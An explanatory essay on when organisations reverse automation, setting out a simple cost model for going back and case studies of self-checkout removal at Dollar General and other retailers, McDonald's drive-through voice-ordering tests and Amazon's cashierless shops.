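# When automation is reversed, and what that implies for the rollout of AI

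## What counts as a reversal, and what going back costs

Automation transfers a task from people to a machine or software. An organisation buys a system, moves the work over and usually lets the old arrangement lapse. Some organisations later go back. Shops have taken out self-checkout machines, companies have cut back their chatbots and rehired staff, and governments have switched off software that decided who received a benefit. These reversals matter for AI because companies and governments are now moving many more kinds of work onto AI systems, and a bad choice does less damage if they can undo it.

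### Reversal, repair and replacement

A reversal is a decision to stop using an automated system, or to reduce its role, and return the work to people or to an earlier method. In a partial reversal, the system stays but does less, or people come back to work beside it. A supermarket that removes all its self-checkouts and reopens staffed tills has made a full reversal. If it keeps half the machines and posts an attendant next to them, the reversal is partial.

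A repair doesn't count as a reversal, because the owner fixes the fault and the system carries on with the same job. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) draws much the same distinction. It defines abandonment as a decision, by people with authority over an algorithm, to stop developing, deploying or using it because of the harm it does or might do. Abandonment is broader than reversal, since it includes systems that were never switched on. Dropping a plan before launch isn't a reversal, because the old method never stopped. Replacing a system with newer automation isn't one either, since no work returns to people or to the earlier method.

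Not everyone would accept partial reversal as a category. In *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance*, Soliman and Rinta-Kahila (2020) reviewed 55 studies of how people and organisations give up information systems. They found five forms: rejection before any use, giving up soon after first use, quitting after long use, taking a break, and replacement. They argue that using a system less is still using it, and that researchers who treat reduced use as giving up blur what they are studying. That seems right for someone who looks at Facebook less often. It fits a supermarket less well, because handing half the checkouts back to cashiers means hiring and training staff and refitting the shop floor, which are the costs of a full reversal on a smaller scale.

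A pilot is a trial in a limited number of places while the old method continues elsewhere. Ending a pilot counts as a reversal if the system was doing real work, but it is the easiest kind of reversal because staff at other sites still follow the old procedures every day.

The number of reversals depends a good deal on how a reversal is defined. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated decision systems (software that makes or shapes decisions about people) that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Only 31 had gone into full use. Public bodies stopped three during development and nine after a pilot, and the other 18 entries were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

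### When going back pays

Suppose an automated system is worth *a* pounds a year to its owner and the old method would be worth *h*. Both are net figures: what the method brings in over a year, less wages, maintenance, licence fees, theft, mistakes and lost customers. Over *T* years, keeping the system yields *a* × *T*. Going back yields *h* × *T* minus the return cost *R*, which is everything the owner must spend to make the move. Going back therefore pays when

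(*h* − *a*) × *T* > *R*

Dividing *R* by (*h* − *a*) gives the number of years the old method needs to earn back the cost of restoring it.

*T* runs until something else would have changed the arrangement anyway, such as the end of a lease or the arrival of a much better machine. A firm that expects next year's software to fix this year's faults has a short *T*, which favours keeping the automation. For public spending in Britain, HM Treasury's appraisal manual, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), sets ten years as the standard horizon for proposals other than buildings, infrastructure and regulations. It also discounts later years by 3.5% annually, so that £1,000 of benefit in year five counts as £842 today. The simple rule leaves out discounting, which makes going back look slightly better than it is, because the costs come first and the gains later.

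*R* has five main parts:

- Staff: finding and hiring people to do the work again. Their wages afterwards belong in *h*.
- Retraining, both for new recruits and for former staff who are out of practice.
- Equipment, such as tills, paper forms, phone lines and office space.
- Contract exits. The Treasury manual has officials count the charge for ending a contract early as part of a proposal's expected cost, and consider what moving to another system would cost when a contract runs out.
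- Repair of harm: refunds, compensation, and the labour of reopening decisions that the system got wrong.

Compensation, the last item, affects the choice only if going back leads people to make claims they would otherwise never have made, for instance because stopping the system looks like an admission of fault. Compensation that the owner owes whether or not the system stays cancels out of the comparison.

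The result also depends on whose losses are counted. A shop bears the losses from theft and departing customers, so it includes them in its estimate of *a*. A benefits office may save money on a system that wrongly cuts people off, because the loss falls on the claimants. Officials following the Treasury manual guard against this by counting costs to households and businesses as well as to their own department. If nobody counts those wider costs, keeping a system can make financial sense for its owner even when it costs the public more than it saves, and pressure to stop using it then has to come from outside.

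### The same shop with and without its cashiers

An invented example shows how much depends on *R*. A shop has replaced its ten cashiers' tills with self-checkout machines. Staffed tills would be worth £200,000 a year to the shop, and the machines turn out to be worth £170,000. Going back would therefore gain £30,000 a year, or £90,000 over the three years left on the lease.

Two versions of the story have the same machines, customers and thefts. In one, the shop kept its cashiers and moved them to stocking shelves, work that covers their wages, and in the other it let them go.

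| Invented figures | Cashiers still employed | Cashiers gone |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting ten cashiers | £0 | £60,000 |
| Training | £2,000 | £30,000 |
| Reinstalling the old tills | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Ending the machine contract | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Repair of harm | £0 | £0 |
| Return cost *R* | £20,000 | £108,000 |
| Gain from going back, (*h* − *a*) × *T* | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| Better choice | Go back, by £70,000 | Keep the machines, by £18,000 |

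Going back pays for itself in eight months if the cashiers are still on the payroll, but takes 3.6 years if they are not, which is longer than the lease. The second shop is therefore right to keep its machines, even though they work worse than cashiers, by £30,000 a year. Its decision to keep them isn't evidence that they work better. This is a mild case of lock-in, in which going back has become so costly that a system stays even when people would prefer another.

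*R* also tends to grow with time, because the shop sells the old tills, former cashiers settle into other jobs, and those who stayed get slower at the work. This slowing is an example of skill erosion, the loss of ability in people who stop practising a task because a machine does it.

### Money already spent

Suppose the shop paid £150,000 for its machines. The table leaves that figure out because the money is gone whether or not the shop keeps them, so it cannot make one choice better than the other. Economists call this a sunk cost, and under the Treasury manual, officials must leave such costs out of an appraisal. But if the shop can sell the machines or use them in another branch, that value counts in favour of going back. It may be small. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that computers and office equipment resell for well below their purchase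 price even when new.

People find sunk costs hard to ignore. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a faster and more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would still spend the last tenth of the budget. In another group, only 10 of 60 would spend $1 million to start the same project from nothing. Raising that sum to $10 million, in case students had assumed a cheap plane must be a bad one, produced the same split.

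Those students had no money at stake, but the buyers in a companion experiment at a university theatre did. Some season-ticket buyers were randomly given a discount. Those who paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets over the first five plays, compared with 3.3 in each of the discount groups. Over the last five plays the difference was no longer statistically significant, so the effect of money already spent may fade, at least for sums of $15. Wang and Keil (2007) later pooled 20 experiments on whether sunk costs lead people to persist with a failing course of action. They found a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects than for others. Managers may therefore keep a disappointing computer system because of what they have already spent on it.

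Even a very large sunk cost doesn't always stop an organization from going back, if it has something to go back to. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila mention the supermarket chain Lidl, which gave up a new inventory system after seven years of development and an estimated half a billion euros, and went back to its old systems. By the definitions above, this is closer to a dropped project than to a reversal.

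### Paying to keep a way back

The invented shop's second version went wrong on the day the cashiers left, before anyone knew how the machines would perform. On the day of installation, the manager thinks the machines are equally likely to be worth £170,000 or £230,000 a year, and expects to know which after twelve months, with three years of the lease still to run. The shop will want its old tills back only if the machines do badly. In that case, a shop that can return cheaply gains £70,000 by doing so, while one that cannot must keep the machines and gains nothing. Because the chance of this is even, being able to return cheaply is worth £35,000 on the day of installation.

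That £35,000 is the option value, the value of being able to change course later, once the manager knows more. It is also the most the manager should pay during the first year to keep *R* low. If £10,000 covers storage for the old tills, regular practice shifts for the cashiers and a break clause in the supplier's contract, it is worth spending, even though there is an even chance that the shop will never use any of it. The money buys a fallback, a working alternative that can take over when the automated system stops.

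Pindyck illustrates the general idea with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $386. The extra $86 is the value of flexibility, and it exists only because the firm can delay the decision and can't recover its money after building. The simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) suggest that, with quite ordinary numbers, it can be best to delay an irreversible project until its expected benefits are twice its cost.

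A firm that can reverse automation cheaply has less reason to wait, since it can install the system, learn from it and go back if it disappoints. Pindyck notes that hiring, training and firing costs make even staffing decisions partly irreversible. An employer who dismisses people on launch day therefore gives up some of this flexibility, and may pay for severance now and recruitment later.

Uncertainty can also justify staying with a system that is losing money. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays to enter a market and pays again to leave it, while prices change unpredictably. The firm should accept some losses before it leaves, because prices may recover and coming back would cost money. The effect is significant even when the costs of entry and exit are small. Pindyck uses the same reasoning to explain why many copper mines stayed open in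 the mid-1980s, when copper prices were at their lowest in real terms since the Great Depression.

This means the simple rule favours going back a little too readily when *h* and *a* are still changing and switching again would be expensive. It also makes motives hard to judge. A manager who keeps a disappointing chatbot for another year may be doing so because of the money already spent, or may be sensibly waiting for the next version. Quantifying this helps only up to a point. The Treasury manual recommends the formal technique, real options analysis, for projects that are hard to reverse, but warns that guessed probabilities can give the result "spurious accuracy".

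### Six questions, and how cases come to light

Outsiders can rarely fill in *h*, *a* and *R* for a real organisation. They can usually find out something about the following:

1. Who decided? The people whom a system hurts are often not the ones who can stop it.
2. What triggered the decision? A rise in theft, a court ruling and a newspaper story put pressure on different people.
3. What was still in place to return to? This covers staff, equipment, written procedures and the legal power to use them.
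4. How long did it take, from the first clear sign of trouble to the end of the system's use?
5. What did it cost, and who paid?
6. What did not come back? Jobs, skills, customers and trust may be gone for good even after the old method returns.

The answers come from an uneven sample. Redden and colleagues built their list by asking experts and searching news reports, government documents and websites, and they acknowledge that it may be incomplete. Of the 31 systems that public bodies cancelled after putting them into use, 17 had drawn critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. A search like this would find scandals and lawsuits anyway but miss an office that quietly let a licence lapse, so we can't tell from these counts whether it usually takes a scandal or a lawsuit to stop a system. There is no public register to check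 the list against.

Companies have even less reason to announce a retreat, and systems that fail without anyone stopping them are harder still to find. Johnson and colleagues did include systems that were still running. Of the 40 algorithms they studied, 24 had been abandoned and the rest were still in use. But all 40 had attracted calls to end them, and the researchers chose among similar cases partly by how much public documentation they could find, so 24 in 40 is not an estimate of how often failing systems are abandoned. No collection of known cases can show how common reversal is. Johnson and colleagues also suspect that the publicly stated reasons are incomplete, and that shareholder pressure or financial forecasts influenced some of the decisions.

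## Self-checkout in shops

At a self-checkout, customers scan and pay for their items at a fixed machine, while one employee looks after several machines. Shops began testing self-checkout around 1990, and it spread quickly in the 2010s, mostly in supermarkets. Amazon's cashierless shops later removed the need for customers to scan items.

Shops adopted self-checkout mainly to cut their wage bills. *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022), by Adrian Beck, an emeritus professor at the University of Leicester, puts labour costs first among the reasons for the machines' spread. It also mentions cheaper, more reliable technology and competition from online shopping. The study comes from ECR Retail Loss, an industry group that commissions research into lost stock. Customers do most of the cashier's work, without pay or training, so shops depend on people who may make mistakes and who gain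 when an item goes unscanned.

### How the machines lose money

Retailers measure these losses as part of shrink, which is stock lost to theft, error or damage. A shop calculates shrink by subtracting the stock it counts from the stock it should have, given what it has bought and sold. It usually reports shrink as a percentage of sales, and small changes in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a rise from 1.5% to 1.6% is 10 basis points.

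Many shops count their stock only once a year. By then nobody can tell whether a missing bottle was stolen, a customer forgot to scan it or the delivery arrived short. When Beck interviewed retailers for ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018), he found that this uncertainty had helped self-checkout spread. Loss-prevention staff suspected a problem but had no reliable figures, so the managers installing the machines could dismiss their concerns. One interviewee recalled that the technology grew so fast that "nobody was really able to measure it".

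Matt Hopkins, a professor of criminology at the University of Leicester, provided better figures in the *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026*, written for ECR Retail Loss and released in June 2026. He used data from 39 retailers with combined annual sales of €1 trillion. According to the university's summary, the most common fault is the missed scan, which occurs in 1% to 4.8% of self-checkout transactions and costs an average of €2.50. Customers choose the wrong item from the on-screen list in about 0.2% of transactions, which costs €1.50 each time. Walkaways, in which someone leaves without paying for anything, are much rarer but cost €88 each.

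On those figures, missed scans cost a shop between €25 and €120 for every thousand transactions. One walkaway in every 3,500 transactions would match the lower figure. A walkaway can begin with a failed card payment, according to Convenience Store, so some are probably innocent. The trade paper adds that most systems for detecting missed scans can't catch walkaways.

Nobody knows how much of this is theft. The retailers in Hopkins's study put the share anywhere from 6% to 80%. Those in Beck's 2022 survey put it at 48% on average, but most respondents worked in loss prevention and were estimating. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 Americans by the loan website LendingTree, reported by Fortune (2024), 15% said they had stolen at a self-checkout.

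The split between theft and error matters because honest mistakes are cheap to fix. When a screen asks customers to check or rescan an item, more than 80% correct themselves. A determined thief will ignore the prompt, so a shop with many thieves may need gates, guards or cashiers.

### Do the machines cause the losses?

Hopkins found that shrink, which covers losses of every kind, rose by an average of 22% in the first year after a store installed self-checkout. Some press reports wrongly described this as a 22% rise in theft. He also found that stores with the machines lost 33% more than stores without them.

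The two numbers come from different comparisons. Comparing stores with and without machines can mislead, because a chain may put self-checkouts in its busiest branches, which might have lost more stock anyway. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026), Hopkins used comparable locations, which helps, but two stores of the same size and type can still differ in local crime or management. Following one store before and after installation removes those fixed differences, but not the effects of whatever else happened that year. If theft was rising everywhere, the increase will look like an effect of the machines. A retailer could settle the matter by choosing at random which stores get machines first.

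In 2018, Beck reported that stores with self-checkout in three grocery chains had shrink (lost stock) between 33% and 147% higher than stores without it. He couldn't confirm that the groups of stores were well matched, and he warned against averaging the results. The 147% figure came from only 32 stores, whose machines did not check the weight of bagged goods. In the same chain, shrink was 52% higher in the 740 stores with weight checks than in stores without self-checkout. At a fourth retailer, which wasn't a grocer, the gap was 8%. It had no more than four machines per store and watched them closely.

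There is other evidence that the machines are at least partly responsible. Both researchers found higher losses where more of the trade went through self-checkout. Beck also had video analysis of €72 billion of self-checkout transactions, in which unscanned goods came to 0.44% of sales and 9.5% of all the shrink those stores recorded. That result doesn't depend on comparing stores, but cashiers miss items too, so not all of those unscanned goods are extra losses. Together, these findings make it very likely that self-checkout raises losses, but how much it raises them in a particular shop is much less certain.

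The percentages are also easy to misread because they are shares of a loss, not of sales. Beck estimated that each 1% of trade moved to fixed machines adds at least one basis point of shrink, so a store that puts half its trade through them would lose at least an extra 0.5% of its sales. He called that 0.5% a 75% increase because he took average grocery shrink to be 0.67% of sales. His 2022 report uses an average of 1.5%, which would make the same 0.5% an increase of only a third.

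Evidence that self-checkout increases shrink does not by itself show that a shop should remove it, because the labour savings may be larger. For a shop with sales of £10 million a year, a 22% rise in shrink comes to about £15,000 on the lower base and £33,000 on the higher, which is roughly the cost of one full-time cashier in Britain. If the machines let the shop manage with three fewer cashiers, it should keep the machines despite losing more stock. Beck's 2018 comparisons leave out labour savings, as he says, and Hopkins asks retailers to do this calculation more carefully.

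*Convenience Store* reports that total losses are no higher than in 2018, while *The Grocer* reports that losses linked to self-checkout have grown as a share of store sales since then. These reports can both be true if more trade now goes through the machines and retailers have cut other losses or got better at controlling losses at each machine.

### Four chains that pulled back

Booths, a supermarket chain with fewer than 30 shops in the north of England, announced in November 2023 that it would remove self-checkouts from all but two of them, both busy shops in the Lake District. Its managing director, Nigel Murray, said customers had found the machines slow, unreliable and impersonal, and didn't blame theft. Staff had to come over to approve every bottle of wine, and shoppers struggled to enter which kind of apple they had picked. Booths competes on service and quality, so poor checkouts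 may have hurt its business more than they would hurt a discounter's.

Dollar General, an American discount chain with about 20,000 mostly small stores, made a far larger reversal. In June 2022 it was testing self-checkout-only stores at 200 sites, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Dollar General Voids Self-Checkout at 12,000 Stores, Citing Shrink* (2024). By March 2024 more than 14,000 of its stores had self-checkout. That month the chief executive, Todd Vasos, announced that the company would remove all the machines from 300 stores and convert some or all of those in about 9,000 others to staffed tills. Customers could use the remaining machines for no more than five items.

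Dollar General cut back self-checkout because of shrink. Analysts and executives said the word 37 times on that day's earnings call, according to ABC 17 News' *Dollar General is rolling back self-checkout in thousands of stores*. To find the worst stores, the company had used AI to analyse hundreds of thousands of self-checkout purchases for theft and mis-scanned items (Fortune, 2025). Vasos also said that customers wanted more personal contact, which may be true, but the company chose the stores based on the losses this analysis found.

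On the next call, in May, Vasos said the company had converted the 9,000 stores during the quarter, according to AllMind AI's *DG Q1 2024 Earnings Call*. That is an average of nearly 100 stores a day. He then extended the change to another 3,000. Reports differ on what "converted" meant. Retail TouchPoints wrote that the chain had removed self-checkout from 12,000 stores, while Grocery Dive wrote that it had "removed or limited" it in the same number. Vasos planned to keep the machines in a small number of stores, most of them with high sales and low shrink.

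Target and Walmart made smaller changes. In March 2024 Target limited self-checkout to ten items in most of its nearly 2,000 American stores, after trying the limit in about 200, and opened more staffed lanes. It gave speed as the reason. Walmart removed the machines from some stores, including one near St Louis and one in Cleveland in April 2024, but kept them in most. Target's change is a partial reversal, since only customers with more than ten items have to go back to using a cashier.

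### Did removal work at Dollar General?

Dollar General's shrink fell a great deal after the change. Kelly Dilts, then its finance chief, gave the second-quarter 2025 figure, which Retail Dive reported. Her successor, Donny Lau, gave most of the others in March 2026, in AlphaStreet's *Dollar General Corporation Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The company's fiscal year begins around the start of February.

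| Fiscal period | Fall in shrink from a year earlier (basis points of sales) |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 68 |
| First and third quarters 2025 | About 75 on average, as the full-year figure implies |
| Second quarter 2025 | 108 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 62 |
| Full year 2025 | 80 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the drop in shrink of 108 basis points was worth about $116 million on sales of $10.7 billion. The drops in the two fourth quarters can be added together because each is measured against the year before, so by the winter of 2025–26 shrink was 130 basis points lower than two years earlier.

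The improvement continued in 2026, apparently more slowly. AllMind AI's *DG Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that in August Lau said shrink had fallen again in the second quarter, but he didn't list it among the main reasons for that quarter's higher profit margin. Import tariff refunds contributed much more. EconoTimes' *Dollar General Raises Fiscal 2026 EPS Outlook After Third-Quarter Sales Rise 4.5%* (2026) reports that in December the company still credited lower shrink and less damaged stock with offsetting part of its fuel bill.

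The timing fits the removal of the machines. Results took several months to appear, but stores that rarely count their stock will notice an improvement late. However, Dilts said in August 2025 that shrink had also improved in stores that had never had self-checkout, and removing machines can't explain the improvement there. There were roughly 6,000 of these stores, since the chain had about 20,000 stores in early 2024 and machines in just over 14,000.

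Something else clearly contributed, and there are several possible explanations. Dollar General had stopped selling some of the most frequently stolen products and was carrying less stock overall. Inventory per store fell by 7% in the year to early 2026, which leaves less to steal or lose. The company also wanted fewer store managers to quit. Shoplifting was falling across the country too. Retailers recorded 12.4% fewer incidents in 2025 than in 2024, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study*, a report on research by the National Retail Federation, the American retailers' trade body. Because the chain began with its worst stores, some of them would probably have improved anyway.

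Ideally, one would compare the improvement in stores that lost their machines with that in stores that never had any, but outsiders can't because the company's headline figures cover the whole chain. As a rough check, the actual fall of 130 basis points was larger than Beck's estimate of one basis point for each 1% of trade would imply. The 12,000 converted stores were about 60% of the chain, so if half the sales in them had previously gone through self-checkout, the implied fall across the company would be 30 basis points. Even if every sale had, which is certainly too high an assumption, it would be 60.

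That calculation shouldn't carry too much weight. Beck called his figure a minimum, and it came mostly from supermarkets, where an attendant usually stands near the machines. Retail analysts told ABC 17 News that Dollar General ran its stores with "skeleton staffing", which leaves it more exposed to losses than most retailers. Losses at an unwatched machine may well be several times those at a supervised one. Still, it is most likely that removing the machines helped and that other causes accounted for a good part of the improvement.

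Removing self-checkout pays only if the saving on shrink covers the cost of the extra hours at the till. In the fourth quarter of 2025, store wages were a smaller share of sales than a year before, which is mildly encouraging. But both quarters came after the conversion, and sales had grown by 5.9%, so this shows only that the chain could still control its wage bill later on with staffed tills.

Company statements about theft also deserve some suspicion, because executives have an incentive to blame thieves for bad results and to credit their own decisions for good ones. EMARKETER's *As shrink rates fall, retailers may have room to eliminate some store friction* reports that the National Retail Federation had to retract its claim that organised crime caused nearly half of all shrink in 2021. Some economists put the share closer to 5%.

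### A city sets the terms

In September 2025, the city council of Long Beach, California, passed an ordinance, meant to curb theft, that requires at least one employee for every three self-checkout machines. The law also limits self-checkout customers to 15 items, bans certain locked-up products from self-checkout and lets people sue a store over violations.

Eleven months later, the city asked managers and company representatives at 13 affected stores about the law's effects. Donegan (2026), in *Monday Morning Coffee*, reports from the city's memo of 21 August that ten of the stores had closed all their self-checkout lanes and the other three had restricted them. Managers complained of longer queues and of rules that were hard to apply, since loose fruit and bottle deposits can push a small basket over the limit. Some chains said they were warier of opening new shops in the city. Union representatives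 said the law had lightened their members' work, improved service and made stores safer, and recommended it to other cities. Costa Mesa, Santa Ana, Anaheim and West Hollywood were considering similar rules.

The council wanted more staff beside the machines, but stores mostly stopped using the machines instead. This is not very surprising given the wages involved. The retailers Beck interviewed in 2018 thought one supervisor for every five or six machines was about right, so the law roughly doubled the staff required. A store with six self-checkouts now needs two attendants, who could instead run two ordinary tills without the risk of a lawsuit when a customer scans more than 15 items. In the earlier formula, the ordinance lowered *a*, the yearly value of the machines, until *h* looked better.

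It is hard to tell whether the law achieved its purpose. Both sides gave the city their opinions about safety, but both had an interest in the answer, and opinions can't show whether theft fell. Stores may also have closed self-checkout lanes partly in protest, and could reopen them if the council relaxes the rules, as businesses have asked. Long Beach does show that a government can reverse automation without banning it, by requiring so much human supervision that the automation no longer saves money. Even stores that hadn't wanted to go back were able to do so within months.

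### Why most chains kept the machines

Despite these retreats, self-checkout has become more established. In stores that have it, 54% of transactions in Hopkins's data now go through the machines, and the University of Leicester calls them customers' preferred way to pay. But usage is an imperfect measure of preference, because a shopper who finds one cashier open and eight people waiting will use the machine whether she likes it or not. An academic quoted by Knowledge at Wharton warns that shops that understaff their tills to force people onto self-checkout will annoy customers and may lose them.

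Even so, many people clearly like the machines, particularly for a few items. *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage* (Neerman, 2026) notes that the 54% of transactions that go through self-checkout account for only 41% of sales, so shoppers with small baskets use it more than those with full trolleys. Item limits such as Target's reinforce what shoppers were already doing. They also make sense for controlling losses, because the chance of at least one scanning mistake grows with the number of items.

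Retailers' investment has followed the same pattern. By 2022 Beck thought that few companies using self-checkout could imagine a future without it, and that the question had become how to control it. Two-thirds of the retailers in his survey said the losses were getting worse, yet they planned to use cameras that spot unscanned goods and software that recognises products. Everseen, which sells such systems, helped pay for the study. In June 2026 Alex Ritchie, head of shrinkage at Tesco, told The Grocer that Hopkins's findings would strengthen the case for spending on measures against scan avoidance and on physical security at checkouts. Walkaways fell by 28% at one retailer that installed exit gates. Missed-scan detection cut losses by 9%, and screens that show customers video of themselves scanning cut them by 12%.

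These are repairs rather than reversals, and they make later reversals less likely because every improvement in *a* weakens the case for going back. EMARKETER suggested in August 2026 that falling shrink gave American retailers room to undo some measures that had made shopping less convenient. Dollar General continued to pursue automation even though the tills in most of its stores remained staffed. On the August call, its management described plans to build systems of AI agents to reorganise work throughout the company.

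### Why going back was fairly cheap

Dollar General could convert 9,000 stores in a quarter because it still had most of what it needed for staffed checkout. Its machines were built so that an employee could operate them, as Vasos explained in March 2024 in PYMNTS's *Dollar General Reduces Self-Checkout Options to Increase Engagement, Decrease Shrink*. The company therefore didn't need to remove them or buy new tills. Its stores also had employees who could already use a till, so the cost of returning was close to that of the invented shop that had kept its cashiers. The main expense was ongoing, because someone now spends hours at the front of the store instead of stocking shelves.

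The nature of the work also made it easy to return to staffed checkouts. A new cashier can learn to scan goods and take payment in days, and an experienced one will not forget much in a year of other work. Each sale is over in minutes, so when Booths removed its machines, it had no old decisions to revisit and no backlog of wronged customers to compensate. Its customers did not need retraining either.

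Above all, most shops had never stopped using cashiers. In the stores Hopkins studied, 59% of sales by value still went through something other than self-checkout, mainly staffed tills. Retailers kept these tills because people with full trolleys, cash or a bottle of wine wanted them, not as insurance. That everyday demand covered the cost of a fallback, because trained cashiers were already working. Stores with only self-checkout, like the 200 in Dollar General's 2022 trial, lose this fallback, and a chain that converted all its stores this way would find a later reversal slower and more expensive.

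## Restaurant ordering machines, unstaffed shops and Kroger's robot warehouses

Dollar General could go back quickly because its shops still had tills and people who knew how to use them. Other companies had built more before they changed course, and some had no tills to go back to. McDonald's had put voice-ordering software into about a hundred restaurants when it stopped. Amazon had built whole shops around cameras. Kroger, one of the largest American supermarket chains, had opened eight robot warehouses, and it paid its supplier $350 million when it closed three of them and cancelled another.

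### McDonald's test of voice ordering

In 2021 McDonald's and IBM began testing software that takes spoken orders at drive-throughs. Customers talk to the speaker as usual, and the software turns their speech into a list of items for the kitchen. According to Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*, the software is appealing because drive-throughs bring in most of the chain's business and taking orders otherwise requires an employee. The software also suggests extra items to every customer, which raises the average bill.

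The test reached more than 100 of the chain's roughly 13,600 American restaurants. The software got even simple orders wrong for some customers, according to CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders — for now*. Widely shared clips showed mistakes such as bacon on an ice cream and hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets on one bill, but they don't show how often the software made mistakes. The best early figures came from chief executive Chris Kempczinski, who told investors in 2021 that about 85% of orders were accurate in the first ten restaurants and that staff had to step in on about a fifth of orders.

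In mid-June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees, the local owners who run most of its restaurants, that it would switch the system off everywhere by 26 July (The Washington Times, 2024). Employees went back to taking the orders. *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* (Morris, 2024) quotes the company as saying that the test had some successes and that it wanted to look at voice ordering "more broadly".

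Neither company has published what the test cost, but going back can't have been difficult. Each restaurant in the test already needed an employee on hand to fix orders that went wrong, and that employee could take over completely. Around 99% of the chain's restaurants had never changed. Their managers were still training new staff to take orders and buying headsets, as they would have done whatever happened in the test. The main advantage of a pilot is that nobody has to set aside money to keep the old method available.

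A pilot also lets a company drop a product but keep pursuing the idea behind it. Rival chains carried on with voice ordering, and White Castle aimed to have it in more than 100 restaurants by the end of 2024, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. In 2026 McDonald's started again with Google, and it is testing a new assistant, ArchIQ, in five restaurants. An anonymous franchisee account on X claims that ArchIQ has handled more than a million transactions, about 90% of them without human help, but McDonald's hasn't confirmed either number (The Washington Times, 2026).

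If the 90% figure is right, the share of orders that need a person has halved since 2021. One order in ten still needs help, so an employee has to keep listening. That limits the saving on wages, but it also means someone is always there to take over. A system that needed help with only one order in a hundred would be harder to abandon, because owners would be tempted to schedule one fewer employee per shift and would then have to hire people to go back.

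This time, McDonald's may also be installing more equipment before it knows the result of its test. PYMNTS cites a report that every American McDonald's is receiving Google computing hardware in preparation for a wider rollout. The hardware may have other uses, since voice ordering is one of several AI tools the company is introducing. But the money spent on any equipment that only ArchIQ needs will be wasted if the second test fails as the first did.

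### The English ticket offices that stayed open

Automation is easiest to stop while the old method is still in place. In July 2023 train companies in England, with the government's support, proposed closing most station ticket offices, 974 in all, over about three years. Passengers would buy tickets from machines or online, and many of the clerks would move to platforms and concourses to help people. The industry pointed out that only about 12% of tickets were sold at a counter.

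Around 750,000 people and organisations responded to the consultation. Many worried about passengers who can't easily use a machine, including some disabled and older people. The two official passenger watchdogs, Transport Focus and London TravelWatch, objected to the closures. On 31 October 2023 the transport secretary, Mark Harper, asked the companies to withdraw the plan.

The government stopped this plan before it took effect, so it isn't a reversal. It is useful mainly for the timing of the objections. Rail rules required the companies to consult the watchdogs before closing an office, so the objections arrived while clerks were still behind the counters. Two years later, acting on the same objections would have meant paying to recruit and retrain staff and refit hundreds of stations, and ministers might well have decided it was too late.

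### Amazon's shops without tills

Amazon introduced its first Go convenience store in Seattle in 2016. To use its checkout system, Just Walk Out, shoppers identify themselves at the entrance with an app or a bank card. Overhead cameras follow them around the shop, and sensors in the shelves detect when something leaves or returns. Software combines the camera and sensor data to work out who took what, keeps a running list for each person and charges them after they leave. Difficult cases would include two people reaching for the same shelf at once, or a child putting a yoghurt back among the sandwiches.

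People helped with those cases. In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system, and that in 2022 about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review, against a target of 50. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to train the software, and checked only the small minority of shopping visits where the software could not be sure what someone had bought.

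These accounts may cover different tasks, since labelling a video for training and checking a customer's bill can look much the same. Amazon has not published figures that would settle it. The answer matters because each sale a person reviews adds to the wage costs that the shop is supposed to reduce. If The Information was right, in 2022 Amazon had moved much of the checkout work to another country and automated less of it than shoppers thought.

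Just Walk Out was poorly suited to large shops. Between 2020 and 2022 Amazon opened 44 Fresh supermarkets in the United States and 19 Fresh shops in Britain, most of them with the system, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*. The article adds that the cameras need high ceilings, which existing shops may not have. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from its American Fresh supermarkets. It turned to Dash Carts, trolleys that identify items as customers put them in and display a running total, so it was mostly replacing one kind of automated checkout with another.

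Amazon then announced in January 2026 that it would close all 15 remaining Go shops and all 57 Fresh stores, Fortune (2026) reported. Most had their last day on 1 February, five days after the announcement, although VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon's store closures may signal for unattended retail* notes that state rules required shops in California to stay open longer. Amazon said it had not found a distinctive experience for customers with an economic model that would work on a large scale, according to The Washington Times (2026).

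The cameras alone do not explain the closures, because the American Fresh supermarkets had begun giving up Just Walk Out almost two years earlier and closed anyway. The system still runs in more than 360 places owned by other businesses in five countries, according to The Republic, and in the break rooms of more than 40 Amazon warehouses. Vending Connection's *Company to Close Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh Physical Stores* repeats Amazon's claim that the system cut the queue in one hospital cafeteria from 25 minutes to three. That figure comes from the seller, but the system plausibly works best where many people in a hurry choose from a small range of goods.

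Amazon had a problem with its Go shops that neither Dollar General nor McDonald's had. It had designed the shops without tills, so it had no earlier method to go back to and no former cashiers to call. It could have installed tills, but it would then have owned a handful of ordinary convenience stores, a business it had never been in. It chose to close them instead. Some of the sites will reopen with staffed tills, but as branches of Whole Foods, the supermarket chain that Amazon bought in 2017.

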